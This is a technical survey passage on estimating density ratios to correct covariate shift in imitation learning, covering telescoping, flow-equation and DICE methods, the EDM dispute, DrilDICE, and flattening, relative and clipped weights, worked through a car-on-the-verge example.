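Least-squares estimation followed by weighted training minimises the last term first, then the one before it. Their method alternates between updating g and the predictor to reduce the sum, and it outperformed two-step methods on artificial and benchmark datasets. It makes the weights somewhat less accurate where the loss is high. In the car example with exact distributions, it would lower the verge weight for policy A only from 10 to 9.8, so any advantage must arise when data are limited. The proof assumes a fixed target distribution, but here the target changes with the policy.

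### When the samples barely overlap

The density ratio is harder to estimate when the two samples are easier to tell apart. If demonstrations and rollouts hardly overlap, a classifier can output either 0.999 or 0.999999 for a learner's state with almost no log loss, but the first output corresponds to odds of about a thousand and the second to odds of about a million.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. They find that it appears when the Kullback–Leibler divergence exceeds about 20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Here, the divergence is the average of log r over the learner's states, and a log ratio of 20 corresponds to a ratio of nearly 500 million. Modest shifts can add up to this much in high dimensions. For example, if 40 independent measurements each shift by one standard deviation, the divergence is 20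 nats.

To find the cause, Rhodes and colleagues estimated the ratio between two normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of one millionth and 1. Their model could represent the exact ratio with a single parameter, and they chose its value by grid search, so neither the model nor the optimiser could explain a poor estimate. With 10,000 samples, the estimate was still far from the true ratio. Over the range they tested, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

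Their solution, telescoping, creates intermediate datasets between the two samples and multiplies the ratios between neighbours:

p₀/pₘ = (p₀/p₁) × (p₁/p₂) × … × (pₘ₋₁/pₘ).

Each intermediate dataset blends randomly paired samples from the two ends. For continuous data, the blend is a weighted sum, with the weights shifting gradually from one end to the other along the chain. For discrete data, it takes some coordinates from each sample in the pair. Each ratio in the chain has its own classifier, though the classifiers usually share most of their network. Neighbouring datasets overlap heavily, so no classification task is too easy.

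In the one-dimensional test, telescoping with 100 samples was more accurate than a single classifier with 100,000. In another test with normal distributions, a single classifier became very inaccurate above 20 nats, while telescoping remained accurate at 80 nats in 320 dimensions. The models in both tests had the right mathematical form, which a real control task doesn't guarantee. In a test with grids of handwritten characters, telescoping with deep networks was also accurate at about 35 nats.

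Telescoping has drawbacks. Errors multiply along the chain, so ten ratios that are each 10% too high give a product 2.6 times the true value. Each classifier also has to work well on inputs unlike its training data, because all the ratios are evaluated at the same point. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this to be a problem but say it needs more analysis. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) instead uses a single multiclass classifier. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) uses a continuous path between the two distributions. The paper tests its method on normal distributions whose means differ by four standard deviations in every dimension, so the divergence passes 20 nats in just three dimensions. The method was more accurate than an earlier path-based one after the same number of training steps, and each step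 took about a third of the time.

For imitation, estimating an enormous ratio more accurately may not help much. If the learner's typical states have ratios in the hundreds of millions, 500 demonstrated states almost certainly include none of them, so there is nothing to weight. Plotting histograms of the estimated log ratios for both samples helps to detect this. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) recommends such histograms because the log ratios become extreme when two distributions share little support.

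### Error rates when the ratio is unbounded

Most classical theory assumes that the ratio has a finite upper bound, and KLIEP's convergence proof also requires a lower bound above zero. A classifier's odds have no upper limit, but Liu, Fan and colleagues note that theory for classifiers usually assumes a specific form for the ratio, such as an exponential model. Their analysis of unbounded ratios requires only that the average of rᵐ over the expert's states is finite for some m above two, and that the relative ratio, a bounded transformation of the ratio, is smooth.

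With equal mixing, the relative ratio is 2r/(1 + r), which never exceeds 2. The method estimates this quantity with kernels, cuts off values too close to the maximum, and converts the result back to an ordinary ratio. Let k be the smoothness of the relative ratio, which is at least ½. With n unlabelled states from each distribution, the root-mean-square error over the expert's states shrinks at least as fast as n to the power

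−[k/(2k + 1)] × (1 − 4/m),

up to constants. Although the assumption only asks for m above two, this bound shrinks only if m is above four. If k = 1 and all moments are finite, halving the error takes about 8 times as much data. If the highest usable moment is m = 8, it takes 64 times as much.

These rates guarantee little about accuracy in rare states. A root-mean-square error of 0.5 could mean an error of 3.5 on the verge and none on the road. Estimating a bounded relative ratio and then converting it back doesn't remove the difficulty either, because the relative ratio with equal mixing is twice the output of a classifier trained on equal-sized samples. An estimate of 1.90 instead of 1.82 still converts to a weight of 19 instead of 10.

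To match the learning rate achieved with a known ratio at every level of smoothness, Liu, Fan and colleagues require at least n to the power 1 + 1/(2k) unlabelled states from each distribution, where n is now the number of labelled examples. If k is ½, a thousand labelled examples require about a million unlabelled ones, ignoring constants. They argue that unlabelled data is usually easy to obtain. In imitation learning, this is true of the learner's states, but it is true of the expert's only if there are long recordings of the expert without its actions.

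Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, add constraints to a neural network that outputs the ratio. The ratios must average 1 over the source data, and for selected functions of the state, the ratio-weighted source average must equal the target average. A penalty on the second moment of the ratios keeps the effective sample size from collapsing. They report well-calibrated ratios and fewer classification errors than unweighted training or the classical ratio estimators. One of their performance guarantees failed on real data, in a pattern that followed the amount of label shift, which weighting inputs is not designed to correct.

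In the car example, the constraint on the average does not determine the weights by itself. A verge weight of 19 satisfies it if the road weight falls to 0.63. Requiring the verge to make up 20% of the weighted data as well determines both weights. An engineer can therefore use constraints to account for rare states that matter, but someone must first identify those states, and the data must contain some of them. The second-moment penalty also reduces the largest weights, including those that should be large.

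### Consecutive states, features and refitting

The standard theory assumes independent samples, but consecutive states in a drive are correlated. When the expert drives, a visit to the verge lasts about two steps, so ten demonstrated verge states come from only about five visits. When A drives, a visit lasts 25 steps, and 500 consecutive states contain only about four visits. The estimated share of time on the verge is 2% give or take 1.1 percentage points for the expert, and 20% give or take 11 for A. Simulating 50,000 steps would reduce A's error to about 1 point, but only more demonstrations would reduce the expert's. Cross-validation should keep whole episodes together, because otherwise the test set contains near-copies of training states.

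A separate ratio for each time step is necessary if each step has its own policy. For a single policy, one overall ratio is enough, because the weighted losses summed over all steps equal T times the loss weighted by the ratio of the averaged distributions. The overall ratio also makes much better use of the data, since 25 demonstrations contain an average of only 0.5 verge states at any one step.

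A classifier that takes the time step as an input is a compromise, since it can share what it learns across steps. *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly gives a single classifier both the state and the noise level in diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in stages. Separate classifiers can work when the inputs are simple. *E-valuator* (2025), which monitors AI agents for failing runs, fits a logistic regression at each step to the scores a verifier has given so far. A few hundred runs were enough for it to control false alarms and detect more failures than other methods.

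The choice of features determines which differences the weights can correct. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* notes that an invertible transformation of the state leaves the ratio unchanged. Features that discard information replace the ratio with its average over all states with the same features. This makes the weights vary less, which is useful if the discarded details don't affect the policy's errors. But if the features omit whether the car is on the verge, every state gets a weight of about 1. Keeping all the information can also cause problems. If the demonstrations come from a real camera and the rollouts from a simulator, a classifier may learn to recognise the simulator's graphics, and its odds will then depend little on the driving.

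Least squares makes it easy to refit the ratio after a policy update. The largest part of its equations depends only on the demonstrations and the positions of the bumps, so if the bumps stay in place, each new policy requires only a new set of averages over its rollouts.

ALICE keeps a running average of each state's weights. If every round contributes the same number of states, this average is exactly the density ratio between the pooled rollouts and the demonstrations, so one classifier trained on all the rollouts so far can estimate the training weights directly. Validation still needs a separate ratio for each candidate policy.

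### The same tool for corrupted demonstrations

Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, use classifier odds to reduce the influence of corrupted demonstrations. They train a classifier to distinguish whole trajectories in a small, verified clean set from those in the main dataset, which mixes clean and corrupted trajectories. Each batch contains equal numbers from the two sets. A trajectory's odds estimate the density ratio of clean to mixed data and, clipped to between 0.001 and 2, become its weight in behaviour cloning. The weights don't depend on the policy, so they need to be computed only once.

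This ratio is easier to estimate than the learner-to-expert ratio. If a fraction f of the main dataset is corrupted, the ratio cannot exceed 1/(1 − f), which is 1.25 for 20% corruption and 2 for 50%. The classifier's exact output also matters less, because with weights capped at 2, any output above 0.667 gives the same weight. In the car example, the same cap would cut the verge weight from 10 to 2. With the road weight left at 0.816, A and B would each have a weighted loss of 0.04, so the correction would no longer distinguish them.

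Pandian and Baheri tested the method on four simulated robots, corrupting the actions, states, transitions or rewards in 20% to 100% of the trajectories. The verified set contained 20% of the expert trajectories. Weighted cloning kept over 80% of its clean-data performance with up to 60% corruption, while plain cloning lost about 0.8 percentage points for each percentage point of corruption. Weighted cloning beat the best alternative in over 93% of the comparisons, with an average gain of 122% when the actions were corrupted. It was 3% to 7% worse in some cases with few corrupted states, possibly because errors in the weights hurt more than the reweighting helped.

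They describe their guarantee as independent of the amount of corruption, but it requires a clipping threshold of at least 1/(1 − f), where f is the corrupted fraction. Their threshold of 2 meets that condition only up to 50% corruption. At 100% corruption, weighted cloning still scored above 10,000 on HalfCheetah with corrupted actions, compared with about 2,500 for plain cloning. The main dataset then contains no clean trajectories to upweight, so the density ratio alone cannot explain the difference.

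## Estimating the ratio without running the policy

The classifier and the other direct methods need rollouts of the learner, which engineers can't always collect. A hospital can't test a half-trained treatment policy on its patients, and a company may have years of driving logs but no simulator it trusts. The engineers then have only recorded transitions, each consisting of a state s, the action a taken there and the next state s′. Most methods for estimating a density ratio from such records come from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how much reward a new policy would receive using data collected with another policy.

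### The flow equation

A policy is in a state either because it started there or because it arrived from another state (or stayed where it was). Suppose that after each step a run continues with probability γ, the discount factor, and otherwise ends, so that a new run starts in a state drawn from a distribution d₀. The average run then lasts 1/(1 − γ) steps, which takes the place of the horizon T. Write h(a | s) and P(s′ | s, a) again for the learner's action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Then

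d_L(s′) = (1 − γ) d₀(s′) + γ Σ over s and a of d_L(s) h(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

The left side of this flow equation is the share of visits to s′, and the right side adds the starts at s′ to the arrivals there. If runs never end, γ is 1 and the term for starts drops out.

To bring in the ratio, replace d_L(s) with r(s) d_E(s):

r(s′) d_E(s′) = (1 − γ) d₀(s′) + γ Σ over s and a of r(s) d_E(s) h(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

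Engineers can estimate d_E from the recorded states, and they know h because it is their own policy. If they also know P, the only unknowns are the ratios, and there is one equation for each. When γ is 1, one equation follows from the others, so the equations determine the ratios only up to a common constant factor. Requiring the ratios to average 1 over the data fixes that factor.

Policy A from the car example leaves the road with probability 0.01 and stays on the verge with probability 0.96. With γ = 1, the equation for the verge is

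0.02 × r(verge) = 0.98 × r(road) × 0.01 + 0.02 × r(verge) × 0.96.

Collecting the verge terms gives 0.0008 × r(verge) = 0.0098 × r(road), so the verge weight is 12.25 times the road weight. The weights must average 1, so 0.98 × r(road) + 0.02 × 12.25 × r(road) = 1. Solving this without running the policy gives the same weights as before, r(road) = 0.816 and r(verge) = 10.

The discount factor affects the weights. With γ = 0.99 and every run starting on the road, A has less time to get stuck, and its verge weight is 8.5.

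### Test functions instead of single states

With continuous states, the data almost never contain two arrivals in exactly the same state, so nobody can check the balance state by state. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, check it for groups of states instead. They multiply the flow equation by a test function f(s′) and average over all recorded transitions. For γ = 1, this gives

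L(w, f) = average of [w(s) ρ(s, a) − w(s′)] × f(s′).

Here w is a candidate for the ratio, and ρ(s, a) is the learner's probability of action a in state s divided by that of the policy that produced the data. If f is 1 on the verge and 0 on the road, L is the weighted arrivals on the verge minus the weighted visits. The candidate is correct, up to a constant factor, exactly when L is zero for every f. Training therefore minimises over w the largest L² that any test function f in a chosen set can produce. It rescales w to average 1, because otherwise w = 0 would make L zero for every f. The test functions can come from a neural network trained as an adversary. If they come from a kernel method, the maximum has an exact formula and no adversary is needed.

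Older methods weight a whole episode by the product of ρ over all its steps, and the variance of that product can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. The flow equation needs only one factor of ρ per transition because w(s) already accounts for the steps before s. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with states arranged in a circle. The recorded policy moves clockwise with some probability and anticlockwise otherwise, and the new policy swaps the two probabilities. Both policies visit all states equally often, so the state ratio is 1 everywhere, even though the products vary enormously.

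In tests on a simulated taxi with 2,000 states, the density-ratio estimate of the new policy's average reward was almost as accurate as one from running the policy. It became more accurate as episodes got longer, while methods that multiply per-step ratios became less accurate. It was also more accurate than those methods on a pendulum and in a traffic simulator.

The ratio is harder to estimate for policies that get stuck. Suppose the data include some wrong actions on the verge and the candidate gives every state a weight of 1. The candidate then puts A on the verge 2% of the time instead of 20%, an error of 0.18. But the imbalance L for the verge is 0.0098 + 0.0192 − 0.02 = 0.009, which is 20 times smaller. For a policy that left the verge as quickly as the expert does, the imbalance would be half the error. Small errors in the data therefore cause large errors in A's verge weight. If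 the estimated chance of returning to the road were 0.03 or 0.05 instead of 0.04, the weight would be 12.5 or 8.3 instead of 10. Estimating that chance with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 400 recorded wrong actions on the verge.

However, the weighted loss can be accurate even if individual weights are not. Liu and colleagues prove that if the set of test functions includes the new policy's expected future reward, the error in the policy's estimated average reward is at most the largest L. The same argument works with the imitation loss in place of the reward.

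### DualDICE

The ratio ρ requires the action probabilities of the policy that produced the data, which engineers often don't know, especially if several people or programs contributed. It can also be very large. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, avoid ρ by estimating the ratio for pairs of states and actions. (DICE stands for distribution correction estimation.)

They start from the same least-squares objective as Kanamori and colleagues, half the average of x(s, a)² over the data minus the average of x(s, a) over the learner's own visits. The second average seems to require rollouts. To remove it, they define a function ν as the discounted total of x that the learner would collect from a given state and action onwards:

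ν(s, a) = x(s, a) + γ × expected ν(s′, a′),

where a′ is the learner's action in s′. This treats x as a made-up reward and ν as its value function. The total from the start of a run covers everything the learner visits later, so the average of x over the learner's visits equals (1 − γ) times the average of ν over starting states and the learner's first actions. The objective becomes

½ × average over the data of [ν(s, a) − γ × expected ν(s′, a′)]² − (1 − γ) × average of ν(s₀, a₀).

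At the minimum, the expression in square brackets equals the ratio. Computing a′ only requires evaluating the policy in the recorded state s′, without carrying out the action.

The expectation is inside a square, so a single recorded next state gives a biased estimate of the square. Nachum and colleagues therefore use the identity ½x² = max over ζ of (xζ − ½ζ²) and train a second function, ζ(s, a), to maximise the objective while ν minimises it. At the solution, ζ is the ratio. ν acts as the test function, because if ζ did not satisfy the flow equation, some change in ν would lower the objective.

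Nachum and colleagues compared DualDICE with an earlier flow-based method that, unlike DualDICE, uses ρ. The two performed about equally well on the taxi task, where both can be solved exactly with matrix operations. With neural networks, DualDICE gave stable and accurate estimates on CartPole and on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, while the earlier method was too unstable on Reacher to learn anything.

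Imitation needs a ratio for states, but DualDICE estimates one for state-action pairs. Its ratio depends on how often the learner visits a state and takes the recorded action there. Learner A never takes the right action on the verge, so a demonstration of that action would have a weight of 0 instead of 10. Averaging ζ(s, a) over the actions recorded in s gives the state ratio, but only if the data include the learner's actions.

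### The missing action

The flow equation for policy A used the 0.04 chance of returning to the road after a wrong action on the verge. A consistent expert never takes that action, so its demonstrations provide no estimate of this chance. If the chance is an unknown q, the verge weight is 0.49/q times the road weight. The verge weight itself is about 0.5 if q is 1 and approaches 50 as q approaches 0. The demonstrations are equally compatible with every value in between.

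This problem extends beyond the car. All of the shift comes from the learner's disagreements with the expert, and a consistent expert's recordings contain no information about what happens after a disagreement.

The estimators can fail badly here. On the expert's data, the method of Liu and colleagues would compute ρ = 0 for every action recorded on the verge. Every transition that starts on the verge then has zero weight, so A appears never to stay there. If the method minimises the sum of the squared imbalances of the two states, it returns a verge weight of about 0.5, which is 20 times too small and lower than the weight of 1 in plain cloning. DualDICE's objective has no minimum in this case, because no recorded transition restricts ν for the wrong action on the verge. A neural network would still return some number, which would depend on how the network generalised.

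Nachum and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every state-action pair the learner reaches has a positive probability in the data. An expert who occasionally makes mistakes would satisfy this assumption, but the mistakes may be too rare to be useful. If the expert took the wrong action in 1% of its steps on the verge, collecting 400 examples would take about two million demonstrated steps.

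One source of the missing information is broader data, such as recordings of worse drivers who do take wrong actions on the verge. Engineers can use the flow equation to estimate the ratio of the learner to this dataset, and train a classifier on the two sets of recordings to estimate the ratio of the dataset to the expert. Multiplying the two gives the ratio of the learner to the expert.

Another option is to use a model of the dynamics. If engineers know the physics, they can simulate the learner and use the methods for rollouts. They can also learn a model from broader data, as Chang, Uehara and colleagues do in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*. Their algorithm, MILO, combines a few expert demonstrations with transitions from a less skilled policy. In the 2021 conference version, they report that MILO succeeded even when that policy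 performed less than half as well as the expert, while cloning the few demonstrations failed completely.

Another option is to assume that the dynamics are locally continuous, so that small changes in state or action have small effects. In *Data Efficient Behavior Cloning for Fine Manipulation via Continuity-based Corrective Labels*, Deshpande, Ke and colleagues (2024) use this assumption to learn a dynamics model from the demonstrations alone. They use the model to generate extra training examples that guide a robot back towards the expert's states, and they test this on real tasks such as inserting a peg. The assumption is plausible for a hand that is slightly out of position, but it would not help with the car, because the car's two actions are not close to each other.

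### Accuracy with deep networks

Broader data make the ratio identifiable, but they don't guarantee that a trained network will find it. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2021) observe in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Marginalized Importance Sampling with the Successor Representation* that most earlier tests used tasks with only a few state variables. They tested DualDICE and a related method, GradientDICE, on simulated robots with up to 376 state variables and on Atari games, where the state is an image. The recorded policies acted with some randomness, so the data contained a range of actions.

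On the robots, the two methods were unstable, especially DualDICE. On Atari, their estimates diverged, with errors that often reached many orders of magnitude. In one test on HalfCheetah, the recorded policy and the new policy were identical, so the correct ratio was 1 everywhere, but both methods still did surprisingly badly. Anyone with a recorded policy can easily repeat this test by checking whether an estimator returns weights near 1 for it.

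Fujimoto and colleagues propose a more stable method, SR-DICE. It first trains a network to predict the discounted total of a set of features along the new policy's future path, which deep reinforcement learning already has reliable techniques for. It then models the ratio as a linear function of the features, so fitting it is a convex problem with no adversary. To test the weights, they generated 1,000 random reward functions and compared each weighted average reward with the true value from rollouts. Correct weights would give accurate estimates for all of them. SR-DICE had the lowest error for over 80% of the reward functions, and for over 98% on Humanoid, the hardest robot task.

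These percentages only compare SR-DICE with weaker ratio methods. In the harder of two robot settings, ordinary value learning, which doesn't estimate a ratio, predicted the reward best on every robot. On most Atari games, the recorded policy's average reward was closer to the new policy's true average than any method's estimate was. Using the recorded average is equivalent to giving every transition a weight of 1. The recorded policy differed from the new one only by taking random actions 10% of the time, so there was little to correct. Still, a method that does worse than equal weights in such a case would be a risky basis for reweighting demonstrations.

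### The dispute over strictly batch imitation

In *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020) proposed EDM, a method that uses only the demonstrations. They argue that cloning ignores information about which states the expert visited, and that adapting online methods to recorded data adds too much variance. EDM aims to bring the learner's distribution of states and actions close to the expert's.

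A policy network for discrete actions usually gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same constant to all the scores in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the network has one unused degree of freedom per state. EDM uses it to model state visits, treating the sum of the exponentials of a state's scores as proportional to the probability of visiting that state. Training minimises the usual cloning loss plus a second loss that makes the demonstrated states probable under this model.

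Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *A Critique of Strictly Batch Imitation Learning*, object that the modelled distribution need not be related to the states the policy would visit. The formula does not include the transition probabilities. Changing the unused constants can produce very different state distributions without changing any action probabilities. In their simplest example, every state leads only back to itself, so the policy stays in its starting state forever, but the model can still assign every state equal probability.

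They also show that the second loss can do harm. In an example with two states and one shared parameter, the learner starts with exactly the expert's policy. The cloning loss is at its minimum, but the slope of the second loss is not zero, so training moves the learner away from the expert. This happens even with unlimited demonstrations, where cloning would recover the expert's policy.

Jarrett and colleagues acknowledged part of this in the original paper. They wrote that their policy and state model are no longer linked through the dynamics, only through shared parameters, and accepted this as a drawback. They argue that learning two related tasks together can improve a network, and that a smooth model of the states is useful when demonstrations are few. They concede that no method can fully undo the damage without interaction. According to Swamy and colleagues, Jarrett and colleagues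 later published a blog post recognising the problem with the notation.

Their experiments do support some benefit from EDM. On four control tasks with 1 to 15 demonstrations, it did as well as or better than the alternatives, with the largest gains when demonstrations were few. On intensive-care records with four possible treatments, it matched 72.0% of the clinicians' decisions, compared with 69.6% for cloning and 70.7% for an offline version of ValueDICE, a distribution-matching method. But the medical test measures agreement on states that clinicians' own decisions led to, so covariate shift doesn't affect it. The control tasks do involve the learner's own states, but better features could explain the gains. Jarrett and colleagues claim that the second loss adds no bias, but Swamy and colleagues' example disproves this for policies with shared parameters. EDM is best understood as a regulariser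 for small datasets, and it can't reveal that A spends 20% of its time on the verge.

### Weighting for the worst plausible distribution

DrilDICE trains for the worst of several possible distributions instead of estimating one. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents the method, which first appeared in a 2024 conference version. The paper focuses on biased recording, where every action is the expert's but some states are over-represented. For example, a camera in one room may record more often than the others, or a sensor may fail in hot weather. *ROIL* addresses the same kind of bias with another robust offline method.

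DrilDICE gives each recorded state a weight w(s). An adversary chooses the weights to make the learner's loss as large as possible, and the learner then minimises that loss:

min over policies, max over w of: average of w(s) ℓ(s) − η × average of φ(w(s)).

The averages are over the data. The function φ penalises weights far from 1, with strength η. The weighted distribution must also satisfy the flow equation. Without this condition and the penalty, the adversary could put all the weight on the worst state.

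A multiplier ν(s) for each state enforces the flow equation, and the best weights for the adversary then have a closed form:

w(s) = max(0, (φ′)⁻¹(y/η)), where y = ℓ(s) + γν(s′) − ν(s).

The quantity y combines the loss in the current state with the change in ν after the recorded action. In the continuous tasks, Seo and colleagues use a smoothed version of total variation distance for φ, which gives w = max(0, 1 + artanh(2y/η)). A state with y = 0.4η has a weight of 2.1, compared with 1.4 under the more common squared penalty, and a state with y = −0.4η has a weight of 0, compared with 0.6. The formula applies only when y is between −η/2 and η/2. Above that range, the penalty no longer limits the weight. Training alternates between updating ν and updating the policy by weighted cloning.

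The missing action limits this method too. All the recorded actions are the expert's, so if the flow equation holds exactly, only the expert's own state distribution satisfies it. That leaves the adversary only one possible set of weights, which removes the sampling bias from the recordings. Suppose a camera oversampled the verge, so that it made up 40% of the examples instead of 2%. Exact DrilDICE would restore the 2% share and training would select A, whereas plain cloning on the biased data would select B, the better driver.

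Seo and colleagues first tested the method in Four Rooms, a grid in which an agent has to find its way to a goal. They used a simple policy class that could not fit every state, and they made one room or one action account for 40% of the data. They also made sure that every state appeared at least once. These are the results when they over-represented the third room, which originally supplied 8.9% of the data. The scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for the expert:

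| | Average score | Worst quarter of runs | Error on its own states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 88.5 | 55.3 | 13.9% |
| Worst case without the flow equation | 88.7 | 55.9 | 13.7% |
| Best case with the flow equation | 94.2 | 76.8 | 9.6% |
| DrilDICE | 95.0 | 80.2 | 8.5% |

DrilDICE had the highest average score in all eight settings, although another method had a lower error rate in two of them. In the third row, the adversary chooses weights to minimize the loss instead of maximizing it. This version scored only 0.1 to 1.2 points below DrilDICE, so preparing for the worst case contributed little here. Most of the improvement came from the flow equation, as one would expect if that equation nearly determines the weights.

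The results were different on three simulated robots with neural-network policies. With recordings rebalanced by state or action, DrilDICE scored highest in 17 of the 18 settings in the paper's table, though the count given in the text is 14 of 15. On Walker2d, with 90% of the data from states near a central point, it scored 77.6, compared with 30.4 for cloning and 7.7 for the best-case version. The exception was HalfCheetah with 10% of the data from such states, where an unconstrained adversary scored 53.2 and DrilDICE 52.5. The large gap between the worst-case and best-case versions suggests that the networks enforce the flow equation only loosely, so the adversary can still emphasise states with high loss.

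When the recordings over-represented certain parts of an episode, DrilDICE scored highest in 11 of 12 settings. The exception was Hopper with data mostly from the middle of episodes, where it scored 25.6, against 27.7 for cloning and 38.7 for DemoDICE, a distribution-matching method. On HalfCheetah with data mostly from late in the episode, its winning score was only 5.7. Each of these scores averages only five repetitions. Seo and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the squared error on the learner's own states and the score.

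The choice of penalty also matters. Replacing total variation with a smoothed squared penalty raises DrilDICE's score on Hopper with mid-episode data from 25.6 to 40.2, but lowers its score on Walker2d with the same kind of data from 52.6 to 14.4. An engineer without a simulator would have to choose the penalty from recordings alone. *A Strong Baseline for Batch Imitation Learning* (Smith, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) points out that the vast majority of earlier work on offline reinforcement learning tuned such settings in the environment used for evaluation.

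## Flattening, clipping and normalising the weights

Whichever method supplies the ratio, a few demonstrated states can receive weights so large that they dominate training. Engineers often cannot tell which of these weights are correct and which are estimation errors, so they usually shrink large weights before using them. Training with weights w(s) is equivalent to training on states drawn in proportion to d_E(s) × w(s), so shrinking the weights moves the training distribution to somewhere between the expert's and the learner's. This adds bias but lowers variance.

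### Raising the ratio to a power

Shimodaira's 2000 paper on weighted likelihood proposed replacing r(s) with r(s)^α, where the flattening exponent α lies between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives equal weights, and α = 1 applies the full correction. Spencer and colleagues mention in a footnote that they often use r-hat(s)^α in ALICE because the estimated ratio is never perfect and can be unreasonably large. They tune α through validation but don't report a comparison of different exponents.

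With α = 0.5, policy A's verge weight falls from 10 to 3.16 and its road weight rises from 0.816 to 0.904. The effective sample size rises from 38% to 90% of the actual sample size. The verge now makes up 6.7% of the weighted data, compared with 2% of the expert's states and 20% of A's. A has a weighted loss of 0.063 and B has 0.044, so training still selects B. The same is true for any α above about 0.36, where the verge weight is more than 2.45 times the road weight.

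The second moment of the flattened weights is the average of r^(2α) over the expert's states. At α = 0.5 this is the average of r, which never exceeds 1, so the flattened weights have finite variance even when r does not. If the expert's and learner's distributions are normal and differ only by a shift of m standard deviations, reweighting the expert's states with flattened weights gives a normal distribution whose mean is a fraction α of the way from the expert's mean to the learner's. The effective sample size is then a fraction e^(−α²m²) of the actual one. In the earlier example with ten shifted inputs, m² is 10, and using α = 0.5 instead of the full ratio raises the effective size of a sample of 100,000 from less than five to about 8,200.

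The reduction is just as large in Ge and colleagues' regression example, where the variance figure was 19 for equal weights and 103,000 for the full ratio. The same formula gives about 175 with α = 0.5.

However, a higher effective sample size does not mean that training makes better choices. A thousand demonstrated states still contain only about 20 from the verge. If the states are independent and the ratio is exact, training with full weights selects A only when four or fewer are from the verge, which happens in fewer than one sample in 10,000. With α = 0.5, training selects A when 14 or fewer are from the verge, which happens in about 10% of samples. Flattening reduced the noise, but it reduced the gap between the two losses even more. It is more useful when the largest weights are unreliable, or when a few examples determine many parameters.

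More data doesn't remove the bias either. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) prove in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* that, for linear regression with a fixed α below 1, the estimate converges to the best model for the flattened distribution. If the model is misspecified, this may differ from the best model for the test distribution.

### Dividing by a mixture

Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, object that flattening still starts from an estimate of the full ratio, which is the hardest version to estimate. If that estimate is poor, they argue, all its powers are unreliable too. Their alternative is the relative density ratio, which divides the learner's density by a mixture of the two densities:

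r_β(s) = d_L(s) / [β d_L(s) + (1 − β) d_E(s)] = r(s) / [β r(s) + 1 − β].

Here β is the learner's share of the mixture. With β = 0 this is the ordinary ratio, and as β approaches 1 all the weights approach 1. No weight can exceed 1/β. The least-squares method needs only one change to estimate r_β directly: it averages the squared estimate over the mixture instead of over the expert's states. The solution still comes from a system of linear equations. (Some papers define the parameter the other way round, so a setting of 0.1 can mean almost full correction or almost none.)

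Yamada and colleagues tested this on activity recognition from the motion sensor of an iPod touch. The classifier learned from 500 labelled examples from 20 existing users and had to work for a new user, who supplied 200 unlabelled examples. These are the average accuracies over 100 runs:

| Task | Equal weights | Relative, β = 0.5 | Flattened, α = 0.5 | Full ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking or running | 80.3% | 88.9% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
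| Walking or cycling | 88.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 85.4% |
| Walking or taking a train | 98.5% | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.3% |

In the cycling task, flattened weights did worse than no weights, which supports the objection. Lu and colleagues report a similar ranking in a one-dimensional regression problem with 150 labelled examples. The average squared error was 0.145 with equal weights, 0.020 with flattened weights and 0.016 with relative weights. A perfect fit would have had an error of 0.010.

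The objection is stronger for some errors than for others. Flattening multiplies an error in the logarithm of the ratio by α. If the estimated verge weight is 19 instead of 10, it is 90% too high, but its square root (α = 0.5) is only 38% too high. An estimate of zero stays zero after flattening, however, and least-squares methods produce zeros when they round negative estimates up. The objection is much weaker for a classifier, because a single output determines the relative ratio for every β, so the relative ratio doesn't have to be estimated separately.

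A mixture can also flatten the weights too much. With β = 0.5, A's verge weight falls to 1.82 and the effective sample size is 98%, but training selects A. It selects B only if β is below 0.40. With β = 0.1, the verge weight is 5.26 and the effective sample size is 69%.

Kimura and Hino (2023), in *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation*, show that the two methods take different paths between the same end points. Flattened weights aim at a geometric average of the two densities and relative weights at a harmonic one. Both belong to the family

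w(s) = [1 − λ + λ r(s)^q]^(1/q),

where λ sets the strength of the correction and q its shape. As q approaches 0, this becomes r(s)^λ, and q = −1 gives the relative ratio with β = 1 − λ. With q = 1 it is a plain average of 1 and r(s). Up to a constant factor, these are the weights r(s) + λ that resulted from penalising the learner's error on the expert's states. They have no upper limit, so that penalty can stabilise the training loop without taming the largest weights.

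Kimura and Hino searched for the best λ and q in a task that involved fitting a straight line to a curve. The average squared error was 160 with equal weights, 33.8 with the full ratio, 31.1 with flattening, 30.0 with relative weights and 28.4 with the best combination of λ and q. Any of these corrections gave most of the gain. The full ratio did worse than equal weights in two of five classification tasks, but the artificial shift was extreme, with a ratio that changed by a factor of about nine million per standard deviation. All these tests used known densities, so they didn't measure the effect of errors in r-hat.

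### Clipping

Clipping replaces every weight above a threshold c with c. The table compares it with the other two methods:

| Density ratio | Flattened, α = 0.5 | Relative, β = 0.5 | Clipped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 | 10 |
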